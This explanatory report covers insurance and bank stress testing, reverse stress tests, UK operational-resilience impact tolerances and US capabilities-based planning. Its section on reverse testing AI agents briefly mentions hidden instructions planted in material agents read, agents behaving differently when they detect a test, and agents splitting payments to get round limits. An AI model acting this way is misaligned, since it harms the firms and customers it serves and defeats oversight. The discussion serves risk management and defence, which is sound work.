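Scenarios now account for a modest part of required capital. FINMA's *SST 2024 Survey* (2024), which covers 131 insurers, reports average shares of 7% at life and general insurers, 5% at insurers that reinsure their own corporate groups, 4% at other reinsurers and 1% at health insurers. These shares are before the reduction for risks unlikely to cause losses together. The survey does not separate the mixing method from the alternatives, or terrorism from the other scenarios.

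### Should supervisors state a probability?

Jeremy Berkowitz's *A Coherent Framework for Stress-Testing* (1999) gives the main argument for attaching probabilities to scenarios. Banks ran stress tests separately from their statistical risk models and could not combine the two sets of results. A manager might learn that the bank had a 1% chance of losing more than $100m and that a market crash would cost it $400m, but not how the possibility of a crash should change the 1% figure. Berkowitz proposed giving each scenario a probability and adding it to the distribution of losses, as the Swiss method does.

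Riccardo Rebonato's *Coherent Stress Testing* (2010) suggests estimating a scenario's probability by having experts map how one event could lead to another and estimate the conditional probability of each link. Experts may find this easier than estimating the probability of the whole scenario at once, but for a deliberate attack they still have to estimate the chance that someone attempts it.

The insurer in the table would face Berkowitz's problem if it considered buying reinsurance for half of the scenario loss. Under the 1-in-200 standard, the reinsurance would reduce its required capital by about 4 if the scenario's probability is 0.2%, 48 if it is 0.5% and 141 if it is 1%. Without a probability, the insurer cannot tell whether the reduction in capital would justify the price of the reinsurance.

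A supervisor can set capital without stating a probability, as the Federal Reserve does with its stress buffer, but the requirement still implies one. If the supervisor required the insurer to survive the scenario in an otherwise average year, the insurer would need 300, the same as if the scenario had a 1% probability. Plausibility standards also rest on an unstated judgement about probability. Stating the probability lets other people dispute it.

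The counterargument is that a stated probability gives false precision. A requirement of 190 may rest on little more than a preference for 0.5% over 0.2%, even though it looks like a measurement. As with the £1bn attack, even fifty years without such an event would not show which figure is right. Cambou and Filipović call the Swiss probabilities highly subjective and note that they generally differ from those in an insurer's own model. The 2006 list looks subjective, since nearly all of its fixed probabilities are 0.1%, 0.5% or 1%, whether the event is deflation, a factory explosion or terrorism.

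The objection is sound if a supervisor presents the probability as a finding, but weaker if the supervisor calls it an assumption, applies it to every insurer and publishes the capital requirement for a range of values. A supervisor who assumes 0.5% for every insurer can still tell which of two insurers is more exposed to the same attack, even if the true figure is 0.1%.

A range can also show when the disagreement doesn't matter. If the insurer in the table holds 250 of capital, it meets the 1-in-200 standard as long as the scenario's probability is below about 0.6%. Experts who estimate 0.2% and 0.5% don't need to agree, but an estimate of 1% would give the supervisor a reason to ask for more capital.

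## Reverse stress tests that start from the failure

An insurer can hold enough capital for every prescribed scenario and still be ruined by an attack that none of them covers. In a reverse stress test, planners choose the failure first and then look for events that would cause it.

The insurer in the first example, which has £1.2bn of capital, could define failure as losing all of it. Its planners would then list what could cost that much. None of the three attacks in its portfolio would alone, but the large and medium attacks together would cost £1.3bn. The large attack would also wipe out the capital if the insurer's investments lost £200m at the same time.

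Next, the planners look for the most plausible route. Both attacks are much more likely to happen in the same year if one group plans them together. The route through investment losses could be nearly as likely as the large attack itself, because such an attack might make markets fall. Finally, the planners decide what to change. They might choose investments that hold their value in a crisis, or buy reinsurance that covers a second attack in the same year.

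The result depends heavily on how the planners define failure. If customers would leave the insurer once its capital fell below £400m, any loss above £800m would ruin it, and the large attack alone could cause a loss of that size.

### The UK rule

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Financial Services Authority (2009), then Britain's main financial supervisor, made reverse tests compulsory by amending its handbook in December 2009. Firms had 12 months to comply, according to Investment Executive. The Basel Committee also recommended reverse tests in its 2009 principles.

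The rule, set out in the PRA Rulebook's *Reverse stress testing*, applied to banks, building societies, most insurers and large investment firms. Each had to identify circumstances that would make its business plan unviable. Although the test started from the failure, the firm still had to assess how likely those circumstances were, and to reduce the risk of failure if it was unacceptably high by the firm's own standards.

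The rule defined failure as the point at which the market loses confidence in a firm and the firm can no longer do business. This could happen well before the firm ran out of money, for instance if most of its trading partners refused to deal with it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) uses the same definition in *Reverse stress testing* (2023) and kept the requirement in its July update (PRA, 2026).

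### Finding the most plausible route

Planners with good data on what drives their losses can search mathematically for the most plausible route to failure, using the Mahalanobis distance to measure how unusual each combination of changes in those drivers is. Suppose a lender would fail if it lost £60m, and it loses £30m for each standard deviation that unemployment rises and £10m for each standard deviation that interest rates fall. As in the earlier example, rising unemployment and falling rates have a correlation of 0.5.

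In units of £10m, the lender's sensitivities are *a* = (3, 1) and the loss that ruins it is *L* = 6. The search is for the scenario *x* that solves:

minimise √( *x*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *x* ) subject to *a* · *x* = *L*

At the solution, no small change in the mix of the two factors can shorten the distance while keeping the loss at *L*. This happens only when Σ⁻¹ *x* points in the same direction as *a*, so *x* must be a multiple of Σ *a*. The multiple that makes the loss equal *L* gives:

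*x* = *L* Σ *a* ÷ ( *a*ᵀ Σ *a* ), at a distance of *L* ÷ √( *a*ᵀ Σ *a* )

For this lender, Σ *a* is (3.5, 2.5) and *a*ᵀ Σ *a* is 13. The most plausible failure is therefore 6 × (3.5, 2.5) ÷ 13, or about (1.62, 1.15), at a distance of 1.66. In that scenario, unemployment rises by 1.62 standard deviations and interest rates fall by 1.15. A rise of two standard deviations in unemployment alone would also cost £60m, but its distance is 2.31. If the factors follow a normal distribution, outcomes near it are less than a third as likely as those near the most plausible failure.

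Interest rates cause less than a fifth of the £60m loss. They still fall by more than one standard deviation in the solution because they tend to fall when unemployment rises.

The distance also gives a probability. If the factors are normally distributed, the lender's losses have a standard deviation of about £36m, so a £60m loss is 1.66 standard deviations from the average. The chance of losing at least that much is about 5% over the period that the data describe. This kind of reverse test therefore also produces a probability estimate, which depends on the same historical record.

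A single scenario can make the answer look more exact than it is. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull, 2026) proposes also collecting other scenarios that breach the limit and are nearly as likely. Among scenarios that lose the lender £60m and are at least half as likely as the most likely one, the fall in interest rates ranges from 0.3 to 2.0 standard deviations, while the rise in unemployment ranges only from 1.3 to 1.9. The lender can therefore be more confident that unemployment is its main weakness than that rates would fall by any particular amount.

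### When the formula fails

The formula works only if losses rise in proportion to each factor. Suppose instead that a bank loses £15m times the square of the change in interest rates, measured in standard deviations. It would then lose £60m if rates moved two standard deviations up or down. These two scenarios are equally plausible, but the bank would need opposite protection against them, and a computer search that starts on one side may find only one.

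*Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (Sparviero and Viola, 2026) presents a method that doesn't require a normal distribution. It starts from a shock to one market, such as a fall in shares, instead of a loss to a particular firm. The analyst selects past days on which that market moved by about the required amount, then averages the other markets' moves on those days.

The average can hide the same problem of opposite dangers. If bonds rose sharply on half of the selected days and fell sharply on the rest, the average would show them barely moving. The average also cannot be more extreme than the most extreme day in the record.

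No formula can account for a channel that the planners don't know about. A bank may discover only during an outage that two of its suppliers use the same data centre. Until then, neither *a* nor Σ includes the dependency, so the search leaves it out.

### The European Central Bank's 2026 exercise

In 2026, the European Central Bank (ECB) had 110 banks run reverse stress tests on geopolitical risk. Each bank had to design a scenario that would cut its core capital ratio by at least three percentage points. The banks could assume changes in central bank interest rates, but not new government support.

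The ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) explains that the ECB set the target capital loss somewhat above the historical median. Over the past 15 to 20 years, in years when a national banking sector in the EU lost capital, the median fall was about 225 to 250 basis points. About a fifth of the banks chose a larger target than the ECB's.

This is a milder standard than failure under the UK rule. A bank that started with a ratio of 13% would still have 10%, well above the 4.5% minimum. Hurlin and colleagues make the standard even milder in their model of the exercise, because they treat 300 basis points as 3% of the ratio rather than 3 percentage points. The same bank's ratio would then fall only to about 12.6%. Their method works with either threshold, but the mistake would lead a bank to much less severe scenarios.

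The ECB compared the shocks with past changes in output, unemployment, inflation and property prices, and found that their severity varied widely. A bank that needs an extraordinary recession to lose three points may be unusually safe, or its models may underestimate its losses. The size of the shock does not show which is true, but a supervisor could investigate by running the bank's scenario through the models of similar banks.

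About a quarter of the banks named a conflict in the Middle East, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Most had settled on their scenarios well before fighting broke out in the Gulf in late February, according to KPMG (2026). Many banks, whatever conflict they chose, expected higher energy prices to push borrowers into default, so preparing for those defaults would help in several conflicts. But the fighting also disrupted supplies of helium, urea and polymers, and KPMG found that few banks had enough data to work out which borrowers that would hurt.

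Some of the banks' calculations were inconsistent. Loan losses occasionally fell when they should have risen, and some scenarios had no clear connection to the loans most exposed to them. Several banks projected little strain on their cash despite the large loss of capital. Eighty-six banks included cyberattacks among the operational disruptions in their scenarios, but these disruptions did not count towards the 300 points. The exercise therefore gives little indication of whether a cyberattack alone could do that much damage.

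The most serious weakness appeared when the ECB compared the banks' plans for recovery.

| Planned action | Share of banks |
|---|---|
| Suspend dividends or cut payouts | 59% |
| Reduce or stop new business | 50% |
| Tighten lending standards | 47% |
| Sell loan portfolios or other assets | 40% |
| Raise new capital | 22% |

Each action may be sensible for one bank but work badly if many try it together. After a three-point fall, the invented bank from the Federal Reserve example has $50bn of capital and $500bn of risk-weighted assets. If it sells $50bn of loans that count in full towards that total, at full price, its capital ratio rises from 10% to 11.1%. If other banks are selling too and the price is 10% lower, the bank loses $5bn on the sale and its ratio stays at 10%.

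The banks planned for different crises, so they might not all act at once. Still, no bank could have found this overlap from its own plan alone. The ECB could see it because every bank reported its intended actions in the same exercise.

The results do not change the ECB's guidance on how much extra capital each bank should hold, although poor risk management could still affect a bank's binding requirement. Banks therefore had less reason to choose a convenient scenario than in an ordinary supervisory test that sets capital.

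### Attackers also start from the damage

Planning an attack involves much the same steps as a reverse stress test. A group that wants to stop a country's card payments begins with that aim, considers ways to achieve it and picks one it can carry out. Defenders who start from the same failure are likely to examine the same weaknesses.

But an attacker cares more about cost than about how rare a combination has been, so defenders should not rank the routes by statistical distance. Suppose the lender's numbers instead describe a payments company, where the first factor is the severity of outages and the second is the number of errors in customer records. An attacker would have to spend £400,000 to make outages one standard deviation worse and £100,000 to increase the errors by one standard deviation.

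| Route to a £60m loss | Outages | Record errors | Distance | Attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most plausible from past data | 1.62 | 1.15 | 1.66 | about £760,000 |
| Outages only | 2 | 0 | 2.31 | £800,000 |
| Record errors only | 0 | 6 | 6.93 | £600,000 |

Judged by past data, the last route is billions of times less likely than the first, but it costs the attacker the least. For attacks on AI systems, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) replaces a scenario's implausibility with its cost to the attacker. The paper does not estimate these costs from real attacks. A security team could start estimating them by attempting the attacks itself.

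A reverse test can find only the routes that its planners can imagine. If a company's planners overlook its software supplier, they may close every route on their list and conclude that the company is safe, whether or not the supplier offers another way in.

AI could lengthen the list. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026) describes simulated networks in which AI agents create thousands of attack scenarios, more than human testers could manage. But a simulated network contains only the systems its builders included. The company can depend less on the list by preparing for the failure itself. With a clean offline copy of its records, it could recover whether the failure came from an attack, a supplier's mistake or a faulty update.

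### The case for reverse testing AI agents

AI agents can take actions such as making payments or editing records. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, argue that analysts generally cannot list the dangerous scenarios for these agents in advance. Attackers keep adapting, for example by hiding instructions in material that an agent reads. An agent may also behave differently when it detects a test. They conclude that reverse testing matters more for AI agents than for banks.

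One of their examples starts from the number of catastrophes a company would suffer. In a simulation of an agent serving customers, a catastrophe is a large payment that can't be reversed. With human review, about 6.6 in every 10,000 sessions still end in one. A company with a million sessions a year would suffer about 660 catastrophes, so they recommend making such payments impossible for the agent instead of relying on review.

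They support this with a limit of $2,500 on a company's average loss in the worst 1% of sessions. In their harshest case, about 0.59% of sessions end in a catastrophe costing at least $50,000. Those sessions make up 59% of the worst 1%, so the average loss in that group is at least about $30,000. Working backwards from the limit shows that the company could meet it only if at most 1 in 2,000 sessions ended in catastrophe.

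The proof that prevention is necessary assumes that review cannot stop these payments at all, although reviewers in the first simulation stop 90% of the harmful actions they check. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that effective review would weaken the result. Their simulated average is about $148,000, so review would have to stop more than 98% of the catastrophic payments to meet the limit. A company could test whether its reviewers stop that many. Nagaraj and Lee stress that their figures are illustrative and do not come from real deployments.

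Their calculations also need a list of scenarios. They choose safeguards against five versions of the attacker, a baseline and four that are each worse in one respect. They consider a moderate push on every front the most realistic attack, and in an earlier simulation it raised harm to between 1.5 and 2.3 times each limit. But they leave it out of the five because its assumed cost exceeds what they allow the attacker to spend, so the safeguards are not designed for it.

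The monograph makes a stronger case about failures that many agents share. In another simulation, a company needs a reserve of $2,245 to cover bad outcomes from one agent. The reserve falls to $153 per agent with 256 independent agents, because they rarely fail together, but only to $782 per agent if all 256 use the same underlying model. Testing the agents separately could miss a flaw that would make them all fail at once, but starting from the failure of the whole group would give the company a reason to look for it.

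Reverse testing is also practical for AI agents because a company can list the actions it permits more easily than the attacks it might face. If an agent cannot send irrevocable payments, the company does not need to foresee every instruction that might cause it to send one. The list can still be incomplete. Nagaraj and Lee warn that attackers may activate unused permissions, and an agent barred from one large payment might make many small ones.

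Ordinary tests can reveal such gaps. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends testing agents on routine work, hidden instructions, system failures and attempts to induce prohibited actions, and recording which conditions the tests did not cover. If an agent splits a payment during one of these tests, the company can add that route to its reverse test and limit the total the agent can send.

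## Impact tolerances in UK financial regulation

Since March 2022, British banks and insurers have had to assume that their most important services will sometimes fail. For each service, a firm decides how long an interruption it could tolerate, a limit regulators call an impact tolerance, and tests whether it could recover within that time. As in a reverse stress test, the firm starts from the failure, but the same limit applies whether the cause is a cyberattack, a flood or a supplier's mistake.

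### What the rules require

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/21 Operational resilience* (2021) explains how the PRA expects firms to apply the binding rules in its rulebook. The rules cover banks, building societies, PRA-supervised investment firms, insurers, and Lloyd's and its managing agents. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Building operational resilience* introduced parallel rules to protect consumers and markets. The FCA's rules also cover payment companies and electronic money issuers, according to JD Supra's *New operational resilience requirements and guidance for UK financial services firms*.

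Firms had to identify their important services and set tolerances by 31 March 2022. They then had until 31 March 2025 to make sure they could stay within those tolerances.

An important business service is a service that a firm provides to outside users and that could, if disrupted, endanger the firm, its policyholders or the UK financial system. Payroll does not count, because its users are the firm's own staff. But if a bank cannot execute a trade until its risk managers clear it, the bank must make that process resilient too.

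To set a tolerance, a firm can imagine the service being unavailable for a day and judge the harm. If the harm would be tolerable, the firm considers longer outages until it finds the point where any more disruption would be dangerous. The tolerance must include a length of time and must hold at the busiest times. The firm can also add a number or value of interrupted transactions. The Prudential Regulation Authority tells firms to ignore the cause and probability of the disruption when setting the tolerance.

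A firm that answers to both regulators may need two tolerances for one service. In the PRA's example, a firm holds securities for its clients. An outage would harm the clients after six hours and threaten the firm after eight. The firm can concentrate on the six-hour limit if it can show that meeting it also satisfies the PRA.

Next, the firm maps the people, processes, technology, buildings and information that each service needs, including those of its suppliers. The firm remains responsible if a supplier fails. Finally, it tests whether it could stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. These tests concern recovery rather than prevention. The PRA doesn't expect firms to "devote too much time" to comparing the probabilities of different incidents.

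### A ransomware attack on a payments service

Suppose a bank sets a tolerance of 24 hours for disruption to retail payments and tests it against a ransomware attack. The bank needs 10 hours to isolate the infected systems, 12 to restore them and 6 to reconcile its records, which means checking that every payment went through once and for the right amount. The total is 28 hours, so the bank exceeds its tolerance by four hours.

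The bank could pay for faster backups that cut restoration to 7 hours. That would keep it within its impact tolerance on an ordinary day, but if the attack came on a payday and reconciliation took twice as long, the bank would exceed the tolerance again.

| Step | Current plan | Faster backups | Faster backups, payday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the infected systems | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
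| Restore the service | 12 hours | 7 hours | 7 hours |
| Reconcile the records | 6 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| Total | 28 hours | 23 hours | 29 hours |

Even on an ordinary day, the bank would meet the limit with only one hour to spare. If every step took 5% longer than planned, it would exceed the limit.

The bank could not pass by reopening before it had reconciled its records, because the PRA considers a service outside its tolerance if the data behind it are unreliable. In a real attack, though, the bank would not have to reopen at the 24-hour mark with records it didn't trust. The PRA says a tolerance should not force a firm into "inappropriate actions".

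As with other prescribed scenarios, the result does not depend on how likely the attack is. But the bank still had to judge how much disruption was tolerable and which scenario to test. The current plan would pass with a 36-hour tolerance. It would also pass with the original 24-hour tolerance if the scenario were a faulty software update that took one hour to isolate, because recovery would take 19 hours. If the attackers in the original scenario also destroyed the backups and restoration took three days, recovery would take 88 hours.

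The 24-hour limit depends on what counts as serious harm. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Indicators of Harm* (2025) distinguishes harm that a firm can put right from inconvenience, which has a short-term effect and no adverse financial impact. A bank can refund an overdraft fee charged after a late wage payment, but it may not be able to repair the damage if a customer's house purchase falls through. Two banks could reasonably weigh these cases differently and set different limits for the same service.

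In a 2018 simulation, before the rules existed, British authorities and 29 major firms and market operators rehearsed their response to a long, broad cyberattack. Financial Institutions News' *BoE reports on 2018 cyber simulation exercise* (2019) reported that the firms differed significantly in their willingness to suspend services, and that this could have serious knock-on effects on the market.

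### Tests across the financial system

A firm testing itself may not learn what would happen if other firms stopped sending payments or cut their connections to it. The Bank of England studies these effects in voluntary stress tests, described in *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*. Its 2022 test concerned corrupted data in a retail payments scheme. One finding was that, besides finding other ways to pay, firms should prepare to reduce the harm from delayed payments, for example by giving customers credit. After the test, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which monitors risks to the whole financial system, revised its own tolerance for disruption to payments and settlement (the final transfer of money or securities between the parties to a transaction).

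In 2024, the Bank asked providers and users of wholesale services, which financial institutions use to deal with one another, to model a disruption to settlement. The three versions were a suspected cyberattack, a confirmed one and a longer one. Participants supplied data and discussed their responses in workshops.

A firm may have to decide whether to disconnect when it suspects an attack but has not confirmed one. Disconnecting early could stop malware from spreading but would also stop payments. The Bank concluded that firms needed to understand disconnection better so that they could keep safe connections open.

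The Bank published the findings in July 2025, a few months after the compliance deadline. According to Financial Institutions News' *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test*, participants were good at modelling scenarios and responding to them but did not fully understand the FPC's tolerance or how an outage could threaten financial stability. Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 cyber stress test* (2025) adds that firms may have no substitute for some wholesale payment services, because these are complex and tailored to their users. A plan to recover by switching providers might therefore not work for these services.

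The Bank launched the 2026 test in April. It concerns the failure of a cloud-computing provider, which could disrupt many firms at once. The Bank designed the test to match a simulation that an industry-wide resilience group ran in October, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The previous simulation involved an infrastructure failure that required a total shutdown and restart, according to the Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024). The Bank plans to publish the 2026 test's findings in summer 2027.

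A real cloud failure occurred in the same month as the simulation, when a power problem on 20 October disrupted one of Google Cloud's three London zones for about eight hours. ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained* reports that customers of the online bank Revolut could not pay by card, withdraw cash or make transfers for several hours. An eight-hour outage would be well within the 24-hour tolerance in the example, so a bank can meet its limit even if customers cannot make payments for most of a working day.

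The outage also shows why firms need to map their suppliers' suppliers. Scott Dawson, chief executive of the payments company DECTA UK, asked how many banks knew whether their backup supplier used the same Google infrastructure as their main one. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank said in November that recent failures at Google and Microsoft showed why institutions should not rely on a single provider of critical software.

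### The Lloyd's broker exercise

Lloyd's tests its market against an operational failure every year. For 2025, it chose the loss of a major broker. Brokers arrange insurance between clients and syndicates and handle premiums and claims. In the scenario, the broker stops responding on 5 January after a cyberattack (Lloyd's, 2026). The next day, the market cuts it off from shared systems to stop malware from spreading. The broker remains disconnected until 19 January, and for part of that time it can send only plain-text emails without attachments.

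About 84% of managing agents expected to stay within their tolerances, 8% did not, and 8% did not know. Some of their other answers cast doubt on these expectations. A fifth of the agents would have waited two or three days before escalating the problem and starting an investigation. That would exceed a 24-hour tolerance, although some insurance services can probably tolerate longer delays.

About 71% of agents had a procedure for disconnecting a broker, and 62% had one for reconnecting it. But Lloyd's found that many of the written procedures were untested. Some agents also depended so heavily on brokers that a policyholder might have been unable to report a loss while the broker was offline.

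In their responses, 43% of agents mentioned paying policyholders directly as a workaround, and 39% said they would go back to in-person meetings, paper files and ink stamps. Lloyd's warned that such methods would be hard to scale up in a long outage and could lead to duplicate payments. Suppose an agent normally pays 200 claims a day, can pay 60 by hand and has set a limit of 1,000 delayed claims. The backlog grows by 140 a day and passes the limit on the eighth working day, before the broker returns.

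### Generous limits and gentle tests

A firm that sets its own limit has a reason to choose a generous one. The bank with the 28-hour recovery could avoid paying for faster backups by arguing that customers can tolerate 36 hours without payments. To guard against this, the PRA requires a firm's board to approve each tolerance and the firm to record its reasons. Supervisors can then challenge the reasoning or compare it with that of similar firms. For payments and settlement, they can also compare a firm's tolerance with the FPC's, but the 2024 test suggests that some firms had not understood the FPC's tolerance well enough to use it.

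Firms also choose their own scenarios and can carry out some tests on paper. The PRA expects the tests to become harder as firms improve, and to include some that firms expect to fail. The board must decide whether such a failure is acceptable and be able to explain its decision to supervisors. A failed test does not automatically raise a firm's capital requirement, as a bad result in a Federal Reserve stress test can, so firms have less reason to avoid hard scenarios, though they may still have to pay for repairs if they fail.

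A supervisor can instead give every firm the same severe scenario. In 2024, the European Central Bank had 109 banks assume that all their preventive measures had failed and that a cyberattack had severely damaged the databases of their core systems. It found "room for improvement" in their ability to recover, according to Finextra's *ECB cyber security test reveals room for improvement*.

British regulators also run a programme called CBEST, in which testers imitate real attackers and try to break into firms' live systems. In their 2025 report, the regulators still found "gaps in firms' foundational cyber defenses", as quoted in American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*. Weak defences make it more likely that an attack will disrupt a firm, but they do not prove that the firm would exceed its tolerance, since it might still recover quickly.

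Regulators have since questioned whether firms could recover from the worst attacks. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that advances in AI required firms and authorities to reconsider whether their arrangements for "deep cyber recovery" were sufficient. In October, deputy governor Sarah Breeden said it was "not enough now to assume that the cyber attackers won't get through", according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches* (2026). Firms had been told since 2022 to assume disruption, so her remark suggests she did not think their existing plans went far enough.

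Breeden wanted banks to consider "bare metal" recovery for their core services. Cyprus Mail describes this as a system entirely independent of a bank's main technology that can take over if attackers compromise that technology. It would be most useful in the 88-hour version of the ransomware scenario, where the ordinary backups are gone.

### Prevention and repeated attacks

The rule does little to help firms divide money between prevention and recovery. Suppose the bank has a 10% chance of a ransomware attack each year and can afford either stronger defences, which would halve that chance, or faster backups.

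| Measure | Annual chance of attack | Length of outage | Expected outage per year | Expected time beyond the 24-hour limit per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 28 hours | 2.8 hours | 0.4 hours |
| Faster backups | 10% | 23 hours | 2.3 hours | None |
| Stronger defences | 5% | 28 hours | 1.4 hours | 0.2 hours |

Only the faster backups would let the bank pass its test. They are the better choice if nearly all the serious harm comes after the first 24 hours, but the stronger defences are better if every hour without payments does the same harm.

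Regulators reply that impact tolerances are only one part of their approach. FPC member Oakes said in *Operational resilience in a rapidly changing world* that firms' risk management should reduce the likelihood of an incident as well as limit the losses from it. In November 2026, the Bank, the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority opened a consultation, which runs until 26 February 2027, on guidance on how existing requirements apply to cybersecurity. The guidance adds no new rules.

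A tolerance also limits the harm from a single disruption and takes no account of how often disruptions happen. This makes the limit easier to keep up to date, because a day without payments is just as harmful when attacks become more common. But a bank with a 24-hour limit could suffer ten attacks in a year, recover from each in 23 hours, and never exceed the limit, even though its customers went without payments for more than nine days in total.

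AI could make that outcome more likely. Oakes said that the latest models could greatly reduce the cost of an attack and the time needed to exploit a weakness. Business Quarter reports that 88% of firms responding to a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority expected the cyber capabilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. The authorities planned a December 2026 exercise on coordinating their response to several AI-related incidents at once, and the Bank intends to include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 stress test.

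The PRA accepts that some firms could not stay within their tolerances if electricity, transport or telecommunications failed. A bank can install generators and rent a second data centre, but how long its payments service would be down if the national grid failed depends partly on how well the government and the electricity companies have prepared.

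## National planning scenarios and capabilities-based planning

Governments have to prepare for attacks that no single company could withstand, such as a long national blackout or the deliberate release of a disease. In December 2003, a US presidential directive called for a set of disaster scenarios that federal, state and local agencies could plan around. Officials wrote fifteen, known as the National Planning Scenarios. The report describing them was still confidential in March 2005, when it appeared by mistake on several states' public websites, according to the Associated Press's *Security Report Outlines Terror Scenarios* (2005).

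### The fifteen scenarios

Ding notes in *Situation Awareness through Feature Recognition* that twelve of the scenarios are deliberate attacks. Four of these involve chemicals and two spread disease among people. The other six are a nuclear detonation, a radiological attack, a bombing, contaminated food, a disease of farm animals and a cyberattack. Only an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane have natural causes.

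According to the government summary *Emergency Planning*, the planners wanted the smallest number of credible scenarios that would show the range of work responders might face. They did not simply list the fifteen most likely disasters. A farm disease requires vets and a bombing requires surgeons, so each adds a different kind of work to the set, even if one is much less likely than the other.

Officials did not attach probabilities to the scenarios, but they still made judgements about likelihood, as did the insurers who picked a truck bomb. The 2005 fact sheet *Strengthening National Preparedness* describes the events as not "exhaustive or predictive", but also as those posing the greatest risk to the country. Ding writes that the scenarios generally reflected terrorists' suspected capabilities and known methods. Officials also told the New York Times, as quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's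 *DHS Planning Better* (2005), that they had no credible intelligence that anyone was planning such attacks. Officials seem to have given more weight to attackers' capabilities than to evidence of their intentions.

### From a scenario to a target

Planners worked out what people would have to do in each scenario and compiled a Universal Task List of about 1,600 tasks. They then grouped the tasks into capabilities, such as treating large numbers of casualties, and set the level of each that governments should reach. The early version of the resulting Target Capabilities List had 36 capability areas, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Preparedness System*. A later version had 37.

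Suppose a region's hospitals can treat 500 extra patients a day, and planners want everyone treated by the day after they arrive. In a hypothetical biological attack, 3,800 people need treatment over five days. The table shows how many are still waiting at the end of each day if hospitals can treat 500 extra patients a day, and if they can treat 800.

| Day | New patients | Waiting, with 500 treated a day | Waiting, with 800 treated a day |
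|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 900 | 400 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,400 | 1,300 | 700 |
| 4 | 900 | 1,700 | 800 |
| 5 | 300 | 1,500 | 300 |
| 6 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The target capability is 800 patients a day, the smallest capacity that meets the aim. The busiest stretch is days 2 to 4, when 3,200 people arrive. The hospitals must treat them all by the end of day 5, which gives them four days. The region is 300 patients a day short of the target.

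The planners did not prescribe how to close such a gap. A region could train more staff, open temporary clinics or arrange help from neighbouring regions. But if the neighbours could supply the extra 300 places only from day 3, about 500 patients would still wait too long. A capability target therefore needs to include a deadline as well as a quantity.

The same places could also serve victims of an earthquake or a bombing, so the region does not have to predict which will happen.

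### Why defence planners stopped naming the enemy

Homeland security planners took capabilities-based planning from the military. In the 1990s, the US Department of Defense sized its forces mainly for two large wars, with the Persian Gulf and Korea as the standard cases. Neither case included an enemy like the one that attacked the United States in September 2001. Less than three weeks after the attacks, the department published a review announcing the capabilities-based approach.

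Bennett, Davis and colleagues (2003) described the new approach as planning around capabilities instead of specific threats or scenarios. The department set six operational goals, including getting forces into regions where an enemy was trying to keep them out. Several countries might try to keep forces out, so planners could work on the problem without deciding which one they would fight.

The main account of capabilities-based planning is Davis's 2002 RAND monograph, *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*. Planners choose a mission, then test each option under varying circumstances, such as how much warning they get, how strong the enemy is and which allies help. They look for options that work in most of these cases rather than the one that does best in a single expected war. Finally, they compare affordable packages of options.

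The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) argued that the older method had failed more because it relied on single scenarios than because it named threats. A plan to defeat a particular country can still be useful if analysts vary how that country might fight. Leaving the enemy unnamed may not make the plan any broader if analysts test it against only one set of circumstances.

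The region with the hospitals could use Davis's approach to choose among three measures that cost the same. Suppose it wants to treat at least 80% of patients on time whatever happens. The invented figures show the share of patients it would treat on time under each measure.

| Measure | Biological attack | Chemical attack | Earthquake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra ward at the main hospital | 95% | 75% | 50% |
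| Decontamination units | 55% | 95% | 60% |
| Mobile medical teams | 85% | 80% | 80% |

A planner who considered only the biological attack would build the ward. The mobile teams are not the best choice for any of the attacks, but they are the only measure that reaches 80% in all three events. They are also safer against an attacker who can see what the region has bought and choose another method.

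A detailed simulation that takes weeks to prepare can cover only a few scenarios, which may be why Davis, in *Capabilities for Joint Analysis in the Department of Defense*, later urged the department to make more use of simple models and human wargames. The department was also slow to develop the tools it needed. Davis records that a senior Pentagon official asked for a general framework for reviewing capability areas around 2005, four years after the department announced the move to capabilities-based planning.

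### Unlimited requirements and limited budgets

Critics object that capabilities-based planning gives planners no reason to stop. Each new scenario can raise the required level of a capability but never lower it, because the region must build for the most demanding one. Planners can always assume that a hypothetical attacker has one more bomb, whereas the size of a named enemy's army limits what they must prepare for.

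For the nuclear scenario, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Adapting Community Call Centers for Crisis Support* lists hundreds of thousands of casualties from a single detonation and 100,000 people seeking shelter in safe areas. If 200,000 of the casualties needed hospital treatment, a region treating 800 a day would take 250 days to treat them all. No region could keep enough spare hospital places for that many patients, so planners have to accept a lower target or rely on help from the rest of the country.

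Davis's definition of capabilities-based planning is meant to prevent this by requiring planners to work within "an economic framework that necessitates choice". Matt Mayer, the homeland security official in charge of state and local preparedness, made a similar point about the fifteen scenarios when he told the New York Times that "we live in a world of finite resources".

But planners with a limited budget must decide which scenarios matter most, and that depends partly on how likely each one is. In the table, the ward treats more patients on time than the mobile teams in a biological attack and fewer in the other events. Suppose the three events affect the same number of people, and a chemical attack and an earthquake are equally likely. The ward would then treat more people on time, on average, if the next disaster had more than about a 64% chance of being a biological attack. A planner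 who buys the mobile teams either believes the chance is lower or accepts a lower average to avoid the ward's 50% result in an earthquake.

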